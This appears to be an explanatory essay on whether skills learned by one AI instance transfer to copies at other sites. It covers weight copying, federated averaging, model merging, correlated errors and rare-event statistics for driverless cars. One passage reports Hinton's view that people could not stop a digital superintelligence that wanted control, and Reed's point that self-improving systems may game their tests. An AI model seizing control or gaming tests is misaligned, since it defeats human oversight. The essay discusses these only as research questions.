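# Instant copying of learned skills across AI instances, and its limits

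## The claim that a skill learned once is learned everywhere

Each new carpenter or process engineer has to spend years learning the trade, much of that time beside someone who already does the work well. An AI model acquires its abilities once. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers in a neural network that hold what it has learned, and the finished weights are a computer file. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model on a million machines, each starting with the same ability.

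Many people who expect AI progress to be rapid or dangerous argue that once one AI system can do a job, every AI system can do it, everywhere, within minutes, whereas each human has to learn it separately. Part of this argument is a fact about computers, but the rest assumes that a job is much the same from one place to another. How true that is varies between lines of work.

An instance is one running copy of a model, and many instances can share identical weights. Copying means running the same weights on more machines. Merging means combining what several instances learned separately into one model. It is harder than copying because the instances differ by then. A site is the place where a skill is used, such as a city for a driverless taxi, a factory for a chip-making process, or a home for a cleaning robot.

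The study of human work supplies two more terms. A recipe is the recorded part of how people do something. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not put into words. A baker's recipe gives the oven temperature and the time, but the baker also knows by touch when the dough is ready and may be unable to explain how. A recipe can be sent across the world in a second, but tacit knowledge mostly passes between people who work side by side, which accounts for a good part of the cost of training a newcomer. A model's weights do not separate the two. Everything the model learned in training, including things nobody could write down, is in the file and is copied with it. Copying a model could therefore spread tacit knowledge as well, whereas printing and the internet mainly sped up the spread of recipes.

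### Hinton on identical digital agents

The best-known version of the argument comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on artificial neural networks. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton notes that digital computers keep software separate from hardware, so exactly the same model can run on physically different machines. This makes the model "immortal", in Hinton's word, but it requires more energy and precise fabrication. A brain, or a low-power analog computer built on similar lines, learns by exploiting the quirks of one piece of hardware, and its knowledge dies with that hardware. A younger analog machine can acquire the knowledge only by learning to mimic the older one's outputs, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process".

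Thousands of identical digital agents can each learn from a different dataset and then average their weight changes, so that every agent ends up with what all of them learned. Hinton says this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 and Gemini can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

In an interview for the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's podcast *Machine Learning*, Hinton compared how quickly people and copies of a neural network share what they know. By his estimate, a spoken sentence carries perhaps 100 bits, and people who talk to each other exchange a few bits a second, or ten if they are lucky. Copies of a network with a trillion weights exchange on the order of a trillion bits every time they share. Hinton concludes that they are billions of times better at sharing than people are. At ten bits a second, a speaker would need about 3,200 years to convey a trillion bits. A common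 estimate for the information rate of speech is higher, around 39 bits a second, but even at that rate it would take about 800 years.

These figures describe the capacity of a channel, not how much useful skill passes through it. A trillion weight changes computed from one afternoon of driving hold no more information about the roads than that afternoon supplied. Hinton's comparison does show that communication between copies is unlikely to be the bottleneck, so the question becomes where the experience comes from.

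A computer can push stored images through a single network far faster than a brain could look at them. Hinton told Mitchell that an agent acting in the real world can't gather experience this quickly, because the world has its own time scale and other agents take a while to reply. He infers that sharing will be an even bigger advantage for such agents, because many copies can gather experience side by side even if no single copy can gather it faster. The inference is sound as long as the experience one copy gathers is useful to the others.

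Hinton dates his fear of an existential threat from AI to the beginning of 2023, when he came to see digital computation as a better form of intelligence than the biological kind because copies can share what they learn. He thinks people probably could not stop a digital superintelligence that wanted to take control.

In another interview Hinton compared the copies to 10,000 people among whom "whenever one person learned something, everybody else automatically knew it". A Korean essay, OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), quotes the line and objects that it misleads the public about how present systems work. Large language models do most of their learning in concentrated periods before a new version comes out. A chatbot that seems to learn from its user is consulting stored text from the conversation while its weights stay fixed. The essay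 also raises the case in which experience on one server favours lowering a weight and experience on another favours raising it. Training routinely averages out such conflicts, but Hinton's figures do not show whether the resulting weight suits both servers.

### Bostrom's digital minds and Patel's automated firms

The idea predates chatbots. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences* lists work by Hanson from 1994 and 2008 on what an economy would look like if minds could be copied, and by Shulman from 2010 on how the ability to copy, delete and restore minds would improve coordination among them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the relevant passage, which describes ten advantages Bostrom expects digital minds to have, five in hardware and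 five in software.

Three of the software advantages bear on copied skill. Under "duplicability", Bostrom observes that users can quickly make as many high-fidelity copies of software as the hardware will hold, whereas each new human starts out helpless and remembers nothing of what its parents learned. Under "memory sharing", he imagines a billion copies of one program that synchronise their databases periodically, so that every copy has whatever any of them learned in the previous hour. Under "goal coordination", he says that a "copy clan", a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid the conflicts of purpose that hamper large groups of people.

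Bostrom notes that direct memory sharing requires a standard format for representing what the minds know, so it would not work between just any two machine intelligences, or among the first software emulations of human brains. He does not address in this passage whether a memory that the second mind can read would be true or useful in its situation.

Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, gives the fullest picture of what copying would do to ordinary work. Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, supposes that AI systems can already do basically anything a human can, and asks what a company staffed and managed entirely by them would be like. He is 25% confident that the essay roughly describes such firms.

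Patel argues that firms today are short of talent because hiring and training are slow, whereas a firm whose talent is an AI could copy it. He imagines Google with a million software engineers equivalent to Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two of its most celebrated, "with all their skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact". Since the firm could spread the cost of training over thousands of copies, it could afford to give each one deep expertise, including knowledge of every system and codebase the company relies on. It could also copy whole teams, so a small group that had worked well together might take on a thousand projects at once. Copies of the chief executive could replace Google's 30,000 middle managers.

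In Patel's account, a central model would send out specialised copies and then merge what they had learned back into itself, preserving and sharing every bit of tacit knowledge. He compares this to how Tesla's driving software can learn from the records of millions of drivers, and he expects future firms to do it far more efficiently than by averaging updates. He cites the writer Gwern Branwen's observation that excellent corporations do not clone themselves and take over every market, because they consist of people, who cannot be copied. Firms made of software would not have that limit.

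Patel makes two qualifications that weaken the stronger readings of his essay. He accepts that a firm's internal planning needs the outside check of market profits and losses, and that a company that grows too large may lose touch with market reality. He also expects that as general talent becomes abundant, scarce industry-specific knowledge and data will become a firm's main protection against competitors. He writes that General Motors could clone people with the skills of Tesla's engineers and still lack Tesla's driving model and the millions of hours of driving behind it.

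### Arguments from very large numbers of copies

Forecasts of sudden AI progress often start with one competent system and count how many copies the available machines could run. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 report *Situational Awareness* is a prominent example. According to *Situational Awareness Summarized—Part 2*, the report argues that developers could speed up AI research enormously by automating that work alone. After a few more years of growth in computing capacity, they could run as many as 100 million "human-equivalent" researchers, possibly at higher than human speed, and these might make a decade's progress in a single year. Superintelligence would soon follow.

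The forecast depends on there being many copies, since a single automated researcher would be just one more colleague. It also assumes that the hundred-millionth copy is as useful as the first. For AI research that may be a reasonable approximation (setting aside shortages of computing power for experiments), because every copy would work in much the same place, on the same kind of code and hardware. The assumption needs more defence for copies that work outside the data centre.

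### The argument in steps

Put in order, the reasoning that these writers share runs as follows.

1. One instance acquires a skill.
2. The skill lies in that instance's weights.
3. Weights copy perfectly.
4. Therefore every copy performs equally well wherever anyone puts it.

Nobody seriously disputes that weights can be copied. Small differences in how machines round numbers can make two instances diverge slightly, as noted in the OhmyNews essay, but they hardly affect the argument. But the conclusion does not follow from the steps above it. Let *P*(*w*, *s*) be how well an instance with weights *w* performs at site *s*. Copying guarantees that *w* is the same everywhere but places no constraint on *s*. To conclude that an instance that performs well at one site will perform equally well at a second, the argument needs the further premise that the second site resembles the first in every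 respect that matters to the performance.

That premise is obviously true for some skills. A model that plays chess well in Lagos plays it equally well in Lima, because a chess position is the same in both cities. The premise is obviously false for others, such as a taxi driver's memory of one town's streets. Most jobs lie in between, and an observer may be unable to tell beforehand which features of the site the performance depended on.

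Patel's example of the copied engineer shows how easy it is to rely on the premise without stating it. A good share of a senior engineer's value to Google comes from knowing Google's own systems. A copy working inside Google keeps all of that value because the systems are the same. At a hospital or a steelworks, the copy would keep its general ability, but its detailed knowledge of Google's code would be of little use.

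Sceptics of instant copying argue that doing a job well depends partly on knowledge specific to the workplace, such as how one machine behaves in humid weather, which customer means what she writes, or where delivery vans double-park on a Friday. No instance can have learned such things before anyone worked there, so even a perfect copy of the weights lacks them. In Hinton's account, a brain's knowledge is hard to transfer because it relies on the peculiarities of one piece of hardware. Similarly, a skill that relies on the peculiarities of one factory is hard to transfer, even when it runs on standard hardware.

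The sceptical view applies to people as well as machines. An experienced engineer who changes employers needs some months to become useful, and nobody concludes that the engineer's experience was worthless. A person can hold the sceptical view without believing that human skill is mysterious or that machines are incapable of it.

### The argument that competence comes only from deployment

A more radical objection is about how an instance would learn the skill in the first place. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that automating AI research will not quickly produce superintelligence across all domains, because systems confined to a data centre would have nothing to practise on. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Reed thinks an isolated system improving itself against tests would get better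 at the tests, but not necessarily at the skills they are meant to measure.

Reed concludes from the record of AI systems that they become good at the particular things their developers let them practise, and that their abilities have stayed uneven for this reason. He cites Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI developers, which describes each environment as a week's work by one engineer to repair one failure seen in a leading model. For most tasks, he says, AI companies lack the data that practice would need. The internet holds a great deal of writing about negotiation or running a company, but few step-by-step records of anyone doing these things. Training on such text is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Software is the exception because the text of a program is the work itself.

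Reed then considers ways around the shortage. One is sample efficiency, the ability to learn more from each example. He doubts that the industry has improved it much, and adds that even a very large improvement yields nothing when there are no relevant examples. Another is simulation, to which he has two objections. The first is that a system without access to real results cannot tell whether it is improving at a task. As evidence, he reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test in which models fix faults in real software projects. The second, more fundamental objection draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek. Much of the information about what is good exists only after millions of people have revealed their preferences through their actions, so no simulator, however intelligent, can include it beforehand.

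The remaining possibility is continual learning, in which a system keeps learning while it works. Perhaps automated researchers could build a learner that masters each new setting almost immediately. Reed replies that they could not tell a good learning method from a bad one without testing it on a varied set of real problems. This is the weakest part of his case, because designers need only enough variety to test a general learner, which is much less than experience of every setting it will meet. Reed appeals to evolution, which had real problems to work with, but those problems did not include running a chip plant, and people still learn to do it.

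Reed warns readers to expect bombastic claims and says his view of what data the companies hold is partly a guess. He also allows that an AI company could get its practice by building factories or other businesses of its own, though this would take a lot of time and money. He expects superintelligence to arrive later than currently forecast, after laborious deployment and data collection.

If he is right, the numbered argument has a problem at its first step, because instances in a laboratory never acquire most skills. Copying would still work. Once an instance has learned something in the field, its weights can be copied as easily as any others, and every additional deployment is another source of practice. Reed and Hinton even agree that real-world experience can't be gathered faster than events happen. Reed credits Patel with a version of his own view, and Patel's later writing gives much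 more weight to learning on the job. None of them establishes how much an instance that has learned its work in one place still has to learn in the next.

### A barrier or a delay

The value of copying depends on how much of what a worker must learn carries over from one workplace to another. Suppose a person needs ten years to learn a trade and one more to learn a particular industrial plant. A copied instance that already knows the trade, but learns the plant no faster than the person, saves ten of the eleven years. If the trade takes one year and the plant ten, copying saves one year of the eleven, and the advantage over human workers is modest.

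The pace of local learning may also change from site to site. If a robotaxi company needs far less work to learn its fiftieth city than its second, because the earlier cities covered most of what the fiftieth contains, then local learning is a delay that shrinks as the company expands. Instances could also learn in many places at once, as Hinton expects. Local learning becomes a barrier if each site takes about as much work as the one before, if the lessons don't help elsewhere, or if conditions change faster than anyone can learn them. Reed, crediting Herbie Bradley, suggests the last could happen if the mix of tasks in an economy shifts in response to the AI systems at work in it.

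Deciding which of these descriptions fits takes evidence as well as logic. Companies have been moving skills between sites for decades, some with software that copies exactly and others with only manuals and visiting engineers. Robotaxi operators have entered new cities, chip makers have built second plants to match the first, and drug manufacturers have had to show that a biological process gives the same product in another building. The questions to ask about these cases are how much the new site still required after everything that could be copied had arrived, and whether those remaining requirements kept the skill from spreading or only determined how fast it spread.

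## What copying and merging transfer between instances

Copying time depends on the size of the file and the speed of the link. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes. The file is 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, and a link that carries 100 gigabits (10¹¹ bits) a second delivers it in 160 seconds.

A single machine sending the file to a million others one after another would need about five years. But each machine that has the file can pass it on, so between machines in data centres the number of copies can double every 160 seconds, and twenty doublings give just over a million copies in 53 minutes. Over 400-gigabit links, this takes 13 minutes. Over a household connection of 100 megabits a second, one copy would take nearly two days.

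AI developers often move weights between machines. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Often one group of chips runs the model while another updates it, so the new weights must be sent to the first group after each update. Licker, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *fabric-lib*, report sending a trillion-weight model from 256 training chips to 128 others in about 1.3 seconds, compared with 10 to 100 seconds for earlier systems. Each training chip sent its share directly to the chips that needed it, so no single link had to carry the whole model.

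At these speeds, preparing the weights can take longer than sending them. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes 260-gigabyte updates that took 0.7 seconds to transmit to each receiving machine but 15 to 18 seconds in total, because the software also had to gather, convert and load the weights. *WeightBridge* (2026) explains that training systems and running systems may store the same weights in different layouts and at different precision, so software must translate between them. Licker and colleagues cut each weight from two bytes to one during the transfer. Copies made this way match one another exactly, but their weights are slightly less precise than those of the trained model.

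### Chips, memory and what the file leaves out

The number of copies depends on the chips available, especially their memory. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes according to the *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025), so the 2-terabyte model needs 25 of them to hold its weights. A million separate copies would need 25 million chips, or about half as many at one byte per weight, though newer chips have more memory. Each conversation also needs some working memory. One set of weights can serve many requests at once. When Licker and colleagues went from 2 simultaneous requests to 32 with the model DeepSeek-V3, the speed of each fell by slightly more than half.

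Smaller models need much less memory. A robot-control model with 3 billion weights takes up 6 gigabytes and fits on one chip. Reading from memory still limits how quickly the robot can react, because the chip has to read the weights again for each step of its output. *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) roughly estimates that reading the weights takes between ten and a thousand times as long as the arithmetic that uses them.

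Copying the weights does not copy the equipment and records an instance works with. A maintenance model sent to a second factory arrives without the first factory's vibration sensors, robot arms, access to the ordering system or log of past repairs. The owner can also copy the log, but it describes the first factory's machines.

A running model also keeps a working record of the task so far, which engineers call the KV cache. Licker and colleagues move this cache between machines separately from the weights. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that discards the cache whenever new weights arrive, so that entries from two versions of the model never mix. If an instance with fixed weights works in an office all morning, everything it has learned about that office is in the cache and in any notes it has saved, so copying its weights transfers none of it.

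### Averaging while the instances learn

The simplest way to merge what several instances learn is to keep them from drifting apart at all. During training, each of *M* copies processes its own batch of data and computes a gradient, a list of how steeply its error would rise if each weight increased. The copies average their gradients, and all of them make the same change:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₘ)/*M*

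Here *η* is a small number that sets the step size, and the minus sign moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error. Since the copies start out identical and change in the same way, they stay identical, and the result is the same as if one learner had gone through all *M* batches. Hinton's argument about digital agents depends on this procedure.

Training in lock step requires every copy to communicate at every step, so one slow or broken machine can hold up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, simulates a cluster of 2.4 million chips that each fail about once a year, so one fails about every 13 seconds. With lock-step training, the cluster did useful work only 40% of the time, even when it could continue with the remaining chips. Dividing it into 16 independent learners raised the figure to 86%.

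The independent learners use a method called DiLoCo. Each takes some number of steps *H* on its own share of the data, then sends the change in its weights. The system averages these changes and treats the average as a gradient for one larger step. This reduces communication by a factor of *H*. Google's newer version doesn't wait for slow learners and gives more weight to updates from learners that have processed more data. The resulting models performed about as well as models trained in lockstep.

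The learners in these experiments split up data that developers collected to train one model. Instances at different workplaces would each have data from their own site, and the sites may require different behaviour.

### When two sites need different weights

Averaging the weights of two instances can produce a model that does worse at each site than the instance trained there. In a model with a single weight *w*, the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, might be (*w* − *a*)² at site A and (*w* − *b*)² at site B. Two instances that learn separately arrive at *a* and *b*, and each has zero loss at its own site. Averaging them gives (*a* + *b*)/2, with a loss of ((*a* − *b*)/2)² at both sites. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 6, the merged weight is 4 and the loss is 4 at both sites.

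Pooling the data would not help, because (*a* + *b*)/2 also minimises the sum of the two losses, so a single model trained on everything from both sites would end up there too. If one site has less data than the other, its loss is even higher. For example, if A supplies 99% of the examples and all examples count equally, the weight settles at 2.04, giving a loss of 0.0016 at A and about 15.7 at B.

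Giving the model some sign of where it is solves this problem, because it can then use 2 at A and 6 at B. The sign does not have to be perfectly reliable. If the two sites are equally common and the sign is right with probability *q*, the model does best by choosing a value closer to the one for the indicated site, and the expected loss is *q*(1 − *q*)(*a* − *b*)². A sign that is right half the time is useless and leaves the loss at 4, while one that is right nine times in ten reduces it to 1.44. Someone still has to supply the sign and find out what *a* and *b* are.

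Federated averaging, usually credited to McMahan and colleagues, is the standard method for training a common model on data that stay where they are. A server sends a model to each participant, or "client", which trains it on local data and returns the new weights. The server then averages these weights, usually in proportion to how much data each client has. Phones or hospitals can use this method without handing over private records.

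Client drift arises because clients take many training steps between averagings. Suppose errors at site B count three times as much, so that its loss is 3(*w* − 6)². A model trained on the pooled losses settles at 5, where the total loss is 12. If each client instead trains to its own best value before the server averages, the result is still 4, with a total loss of 16. Averaging more often brings the result closer to 5 but requires more communication.

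Sant, Luque and Escolano treated each of eight languages as a separate client in *Optimizing Multilingual LLMs via Federated Learning* (2026). Each client had 48,960 instructions with answers in its language and tuned a small add-on to the same 2-billion-weight language model. The table gives the ROUGE-L scores, which measure from 0 to 1 how much an answer overlaps with a reference answer.

| Language | Base model | Specialist in that language | Federated average | One model on pooled data |
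|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.307 | 0.351 | 0.330 | 0.353 |
| Spanish | 0.215 | 0.248 | 0.229 | 0.258 |
| German | 0.170 | 0.212 | 0.194 | 0.223 |
| Catalan | 0.207 | 0.253 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
| Danish | 0.160 | 0.228 | 0.189 | 0.231 |
| Serbian | 0.074 | 0.207 | 0.162 | 0.203 |
| Croatian | 0.126 | 0.211 | 0.174 | 0.217 |
| Basque | 0.080 | 0.143 | 0.110 | 0.147 |

The averaged model improved on the base model in every language, but it kept only two-fifths to two-thirds of each specialist's gain in its own language. The pooled-data model beat every specialist except the Serbian one. Pooling works here, unlike in the two-site example, because languages have much in common and the model can tell from a question's language which "site" it comes from.

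The comparison is somewhat unfair to averaging, since the averaging run stopped after about a sixteenth as many training steps as the pooled one. Sant and colleagues think it stopped improving early because the clients' updates conflicted. When they mixed the languages so that only 15% of each client's data was exclusive to its own language, the mean score rose from 0.203 to 0.221, compared with 0.237 for pooling.

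The results also show forgetting, in which new training damages an ability the model already had. Tuning on Catalan lowered the Spanish score from 0.215 to 0.131, well below the base model's score, although the two languages are closely related. An instance that adapts to one site may therefore get worse at another where it used to do well.

Other experiments give conflicting results on how much differences between clients' data matter. Park, Yeo and Lee (2025), in *OvA-LP*, divided an image-recognition task among 100 clients with very different data. Two leading methods kept only 10.1% and 34.5% of the accuracy they had when all clients' data were alike. A method that freezes the pretrained part of the model, which limits how far clients can drift, kept 95.9%. On an easier set of images, *Federated Lightweight Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that plain averaging still reached 93.8% under strong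 skew when the clients started from a pretrained model. *Federated Customization of Large Models* (2026) gave one client mostly Italian restaurants to describe and another mostly French ones, and raising the skew from 40% to 80% lowered performance by about 3 percent. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a review of the governance problems of such training, states that differing data do not harm DiLoCo-style methods at all.

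A small drop in an overall score can conceal a large drop on one task or class. *Federated Foundation Models Fine-Tuning with Heterogeneous Compressed Clients* (2026) reports a fall from 74.7% to 56.3% on one test of commonsense reasoning, while scores on others barely changed. In *SafeLM* (2026), 50 clients trained a model to classify network traffic. As their data diverged, overall accuracy fell only from 98.0% to 94.2%. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.989 to 0.971 for ordinary traffic and from 0.927 to 0.854 for bot traffic. Small classes and those that resemble others lost the most. An unusual hazard that only a few sites have seen is similarly vulnerable, because the average contains little evidence of it.

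### Merging models that have learned apart

Companies and hobbyists often start from the same base model and fine-tune it separately for different skills, such as mathematics or programming. Merging these models means subtracting the base weights from each, averaging the differences and adding the average back to the base. This method needs no further training or access to anyone's data, so it comes closest to the merging that Patel imagines.

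How well merging works varies widely. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, merged a mathematics specialist with a programming specialist. On a set of school maths problems, the mathematics specialist scored 84.4%, the programming specialist 81.8%, and the merged model 22.0%. On a programming test, they scored 34.1%, 59.8% and 13.4% respectively. Of 22 merges, 7 were destructive in this way, 15 did no harm, and none fell in between.

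Lee and colleagues trace the damage to interference, which they measure as the variance of the specialists' changes to each weight. If one specialist raises a weight by 3 and the other lowers it by 1, the average change is 1 and the variance is 4, so most of what either specialist did to that weight is lost. A score based on this variance flagged five of the seven destructive merges and none of the harmless ones. They then predicted the results of 14 further merges before testing them and got 12 right.

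In one experiment, researchers trained two models from the same base, one on Japanese web text and the other on biomedical abstracts. At a fixed learning rate, interference between the models grew roughly with the square root of the amount of training. After each had trained on a billion words or word fragments, they could still be merged without harm. After another billion at five times the learning rate, both had improved in their own fields, but the merged model scored 20.3 points below the base model. If this pattern is general, instances become harder to merge as they learn more on their own, and a company that wants to combine their experience has to start merging them early and repeat it frequently.

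Lee and colleagues repair the merger by averaging the changes and then discarding most of the result. The repaired merger of the two specialists averages 67.8% over six tests, compared with 68.0% for the base model. The repair avoids the collapse but does not transfer much of the specialists' skill. On harder mathematics problems, the merged model scores 30.2%, compared with 53.6% for the mathematics specialist.

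Merging may add little even when it does no harm. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) tested six merging methods on four base models, with up to 12 publicly available fine-tuned versions of each, whose purposes sometimes overlapped or conflicted. Across 16 benchmarks, only the oldest and simplest method, which essentially adds up the changes made by fine-tuning, reliably improved on the base model, usually by less than 1%. The benchmarks measured general ability, so they may have missed specialised knowledge that survived merging.

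Preparing specialists for merging appears to help a great deal. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) describes extra training that adapts them to one another beforehand. With the specialists' own scores set at 100, the best merged models averaged 102.9 in one model family and 104.6 in another, across five specialisms including code, mathematics and safety. Interference is therefore avoidable, at least when merging a handful of specialists whose developers can retrain them.

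Another approach is to exchange modules instead of averaging. In *Lightweight Learner for Shared Knowledge Lifelong Learning* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2023), 102 agents had the same frozen network, and each learned one image-classification task, such as naming flowers or landmarks, in its own small module. The agents then exchanged modules, and every agent could do all 102 tasks. USC Viterbi, the engineering school where the lead researchers worked, reports a 101.5-fold time saving, nearly the maximum possible.

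Each agent also received summary information about the images each module was trained on, and a "task mapper" used it to decide which module a new image needed. The image itself serves as the sign from the two-site example, because a flower looks nothing like a chest X-ray. But two factories that run the same machine at different settings might produce identical pictures, and then the mapper would need another clue. Ge and colleagues also warn against sharing local knowledge that could mislead agents elsewhere. *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge* (Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues, 2024) lists among the open questions how one agent among thousands or millions would work out which shared information is relevant to it.

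### Shared blind spots

Copying a model transfers its mistakes along with its skills. If ten independent inspectors each miss a certain defect one time in ten, all ten will miss it once in ten billion cases. Ten copies of one model given the same picture will all detect the defect or all miss it, apart from random variation in their outputs. Having the copies vote can remove that variation but not errors in their shared weights.

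Even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Competition between suppliers may therefore protect less against shared mistakes than expected, and perhaps even less as models improve.

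*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that shared errors weaken majority voting. When models got a question wrong, 87% of them on average chose the same wrong answer. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, worse than the best single model at 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. Models may also be confident when they err together. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found this across two companies' models, but the result was based on only 12 shared errors and was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

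Economists and computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same model. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which every employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a language model drawn at random from a set of 20, about 20% got none. If all the employers used one model and one job description, they would pick the same people and 75% would get none. Peng and Garg, who also worked on the study, have argued elsewhere that monoculture can still benefit applicants on average, because about as many people get hired and those whom every employer wants have more choice of where to work.

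The best argument for identical copies is that a correction reaches all of them at once. A company that discovers a bad habit among 10,000 employees has to retrain them all, and some will relapse. Developers can correct every copy of a model by fixing one set of weights and sending it out, as they already do routinely during training. Soltoggio and colleagues add that agents that share what they learn need not all repeat a dangerous experience.

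Running many copies also exposes errors sooner. One full-time worker would encounter a fault that appears once in 10,000 hours of work about every five years, whereas 10,000 copies working at the same time would encounter it once an hour. The operator finds out quickly, but the fault keeps recurring at that rate until a repair is ready, as when every car in a robotaxi fleet makes the same mistake. The repair changes the weights at every site, so developers have to check that it doesn't cause errors in situations the old weights handled correctly.

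## How much experience it takes to cover rare events

Many copies find rare faults quickly and can share one correction, but how reliable this makes a skill depends on how many kinds of rare event there are. Engineers use "long tail" to mean the many kinds of event that are each rare but together common enough to matter. For a driverless car, these might include a mattress falling off a truck, a loose horse, or a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

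Developers have to make a system handle rare events and also prove that it does. A self-driving car might already be safer than human drivers but have too short a record to show it. Another might have a clean record only because it hasn't yet encountered an event it can't handle.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible after a clean record, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* that would give such a record only a 5% chance:

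(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. A robot that has washed 300 glasses without breaking any may still break one in a hundred.

In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles Americans drove. Driverless cars would therefore have to cover 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need about 12.5 years. More copies would cover the same total distance in less time. Kalra (2016) notes in *With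 Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars could do it in six weeks.

One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 580 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The mileage needed to show an improvement over human drivers depends on its size. If *H* is the human death rate and the cars' true rate is lower by a fraction *A*, Kalra and Paddock's formula simplifies to

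*n* ≈ 6.2 × (1 − *A*)/(*A*² × *H*)

To have an 80% chance of detecting, at 95% confidence, that cars are 20% safer, a tester needs 11 billion miles of driving, or 5 billion if the tester accepts a 50% chance of missing the difference. If the cars are only 5% safer, the tester needs 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock's results show that detecting improvements in injury or crash rates takes far less driving, because injuries and crashes are more frequent than deaths.

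| What the tester wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, after a clean record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detection | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

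Kalra and Paddock consider these figures optimistic because the calculations treat the human death rate as known and fixed. The rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. A very large improvement is much easier to show, though. Cars with a tenth of the human death rate would have about a 74% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

### What the driverless record shows so far

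When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years. The project has since become Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, compared with just over 220 million three months earlier.

Waymo's total is almost exactly RAND's 275 million miles, but RAND's figure applies only to a record without deaths. Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes and says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison. RAND's benchmark also covers all types of American roads, while Waymo compares crash rates only on surface streets in five metropolitan areas.

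The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its figures imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. The analysis is Waymo's own, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require, and other researchers can download the data.

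The rule of three also assumes that *p* stays the same throughout. Waymo combines miles from many software releases because dividing them would leave too few for each. Strictly, a new release begins with no miles, since it may contain a fault that its predecessors lacked. The earlier record is still good evidence if the changes are small and the developers test them well.

Tesla has driven much less without a human supervisor in the car. Its total passed a million miles by early September 2026, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). A million miles without a death would put the upper bound on the death rate at 300 per 100 million miles, about 275 times the human rate. Tesla has since claimed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not determine whether that figure includes supervised driving.

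At about 200 million miles a year, Waymo would need more than 50 years to drive 11 billion miles. If its annual mileage doubled each year, it would get there in the sixth year. A growing fleet could therefore eventually drive enough miles for the proof, but it would have to expand before the proof was complete.

### Estimating how much is still unseen

A developer who wants a system to learn rare events would like to know how many remain to be discovered. Nobody can count them directly, but it is possible to estimate the missing mass, the probability that the next event is of a kind not yet seen. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked out how to do this while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. The Good-Turing estimate is

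missing mass ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once)/(total number of observations)

This works because an observation whose kind appears only once in the record would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. The proportion of such observations is therefore a good guide to how often the next observation will be new.

Suppose a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual events. Its engineers sort them into 660 kinds, 440 of which appear only once. The estimated missing mass is 440/10,000, so about 4.4% of future unusual events will be of a new kind.

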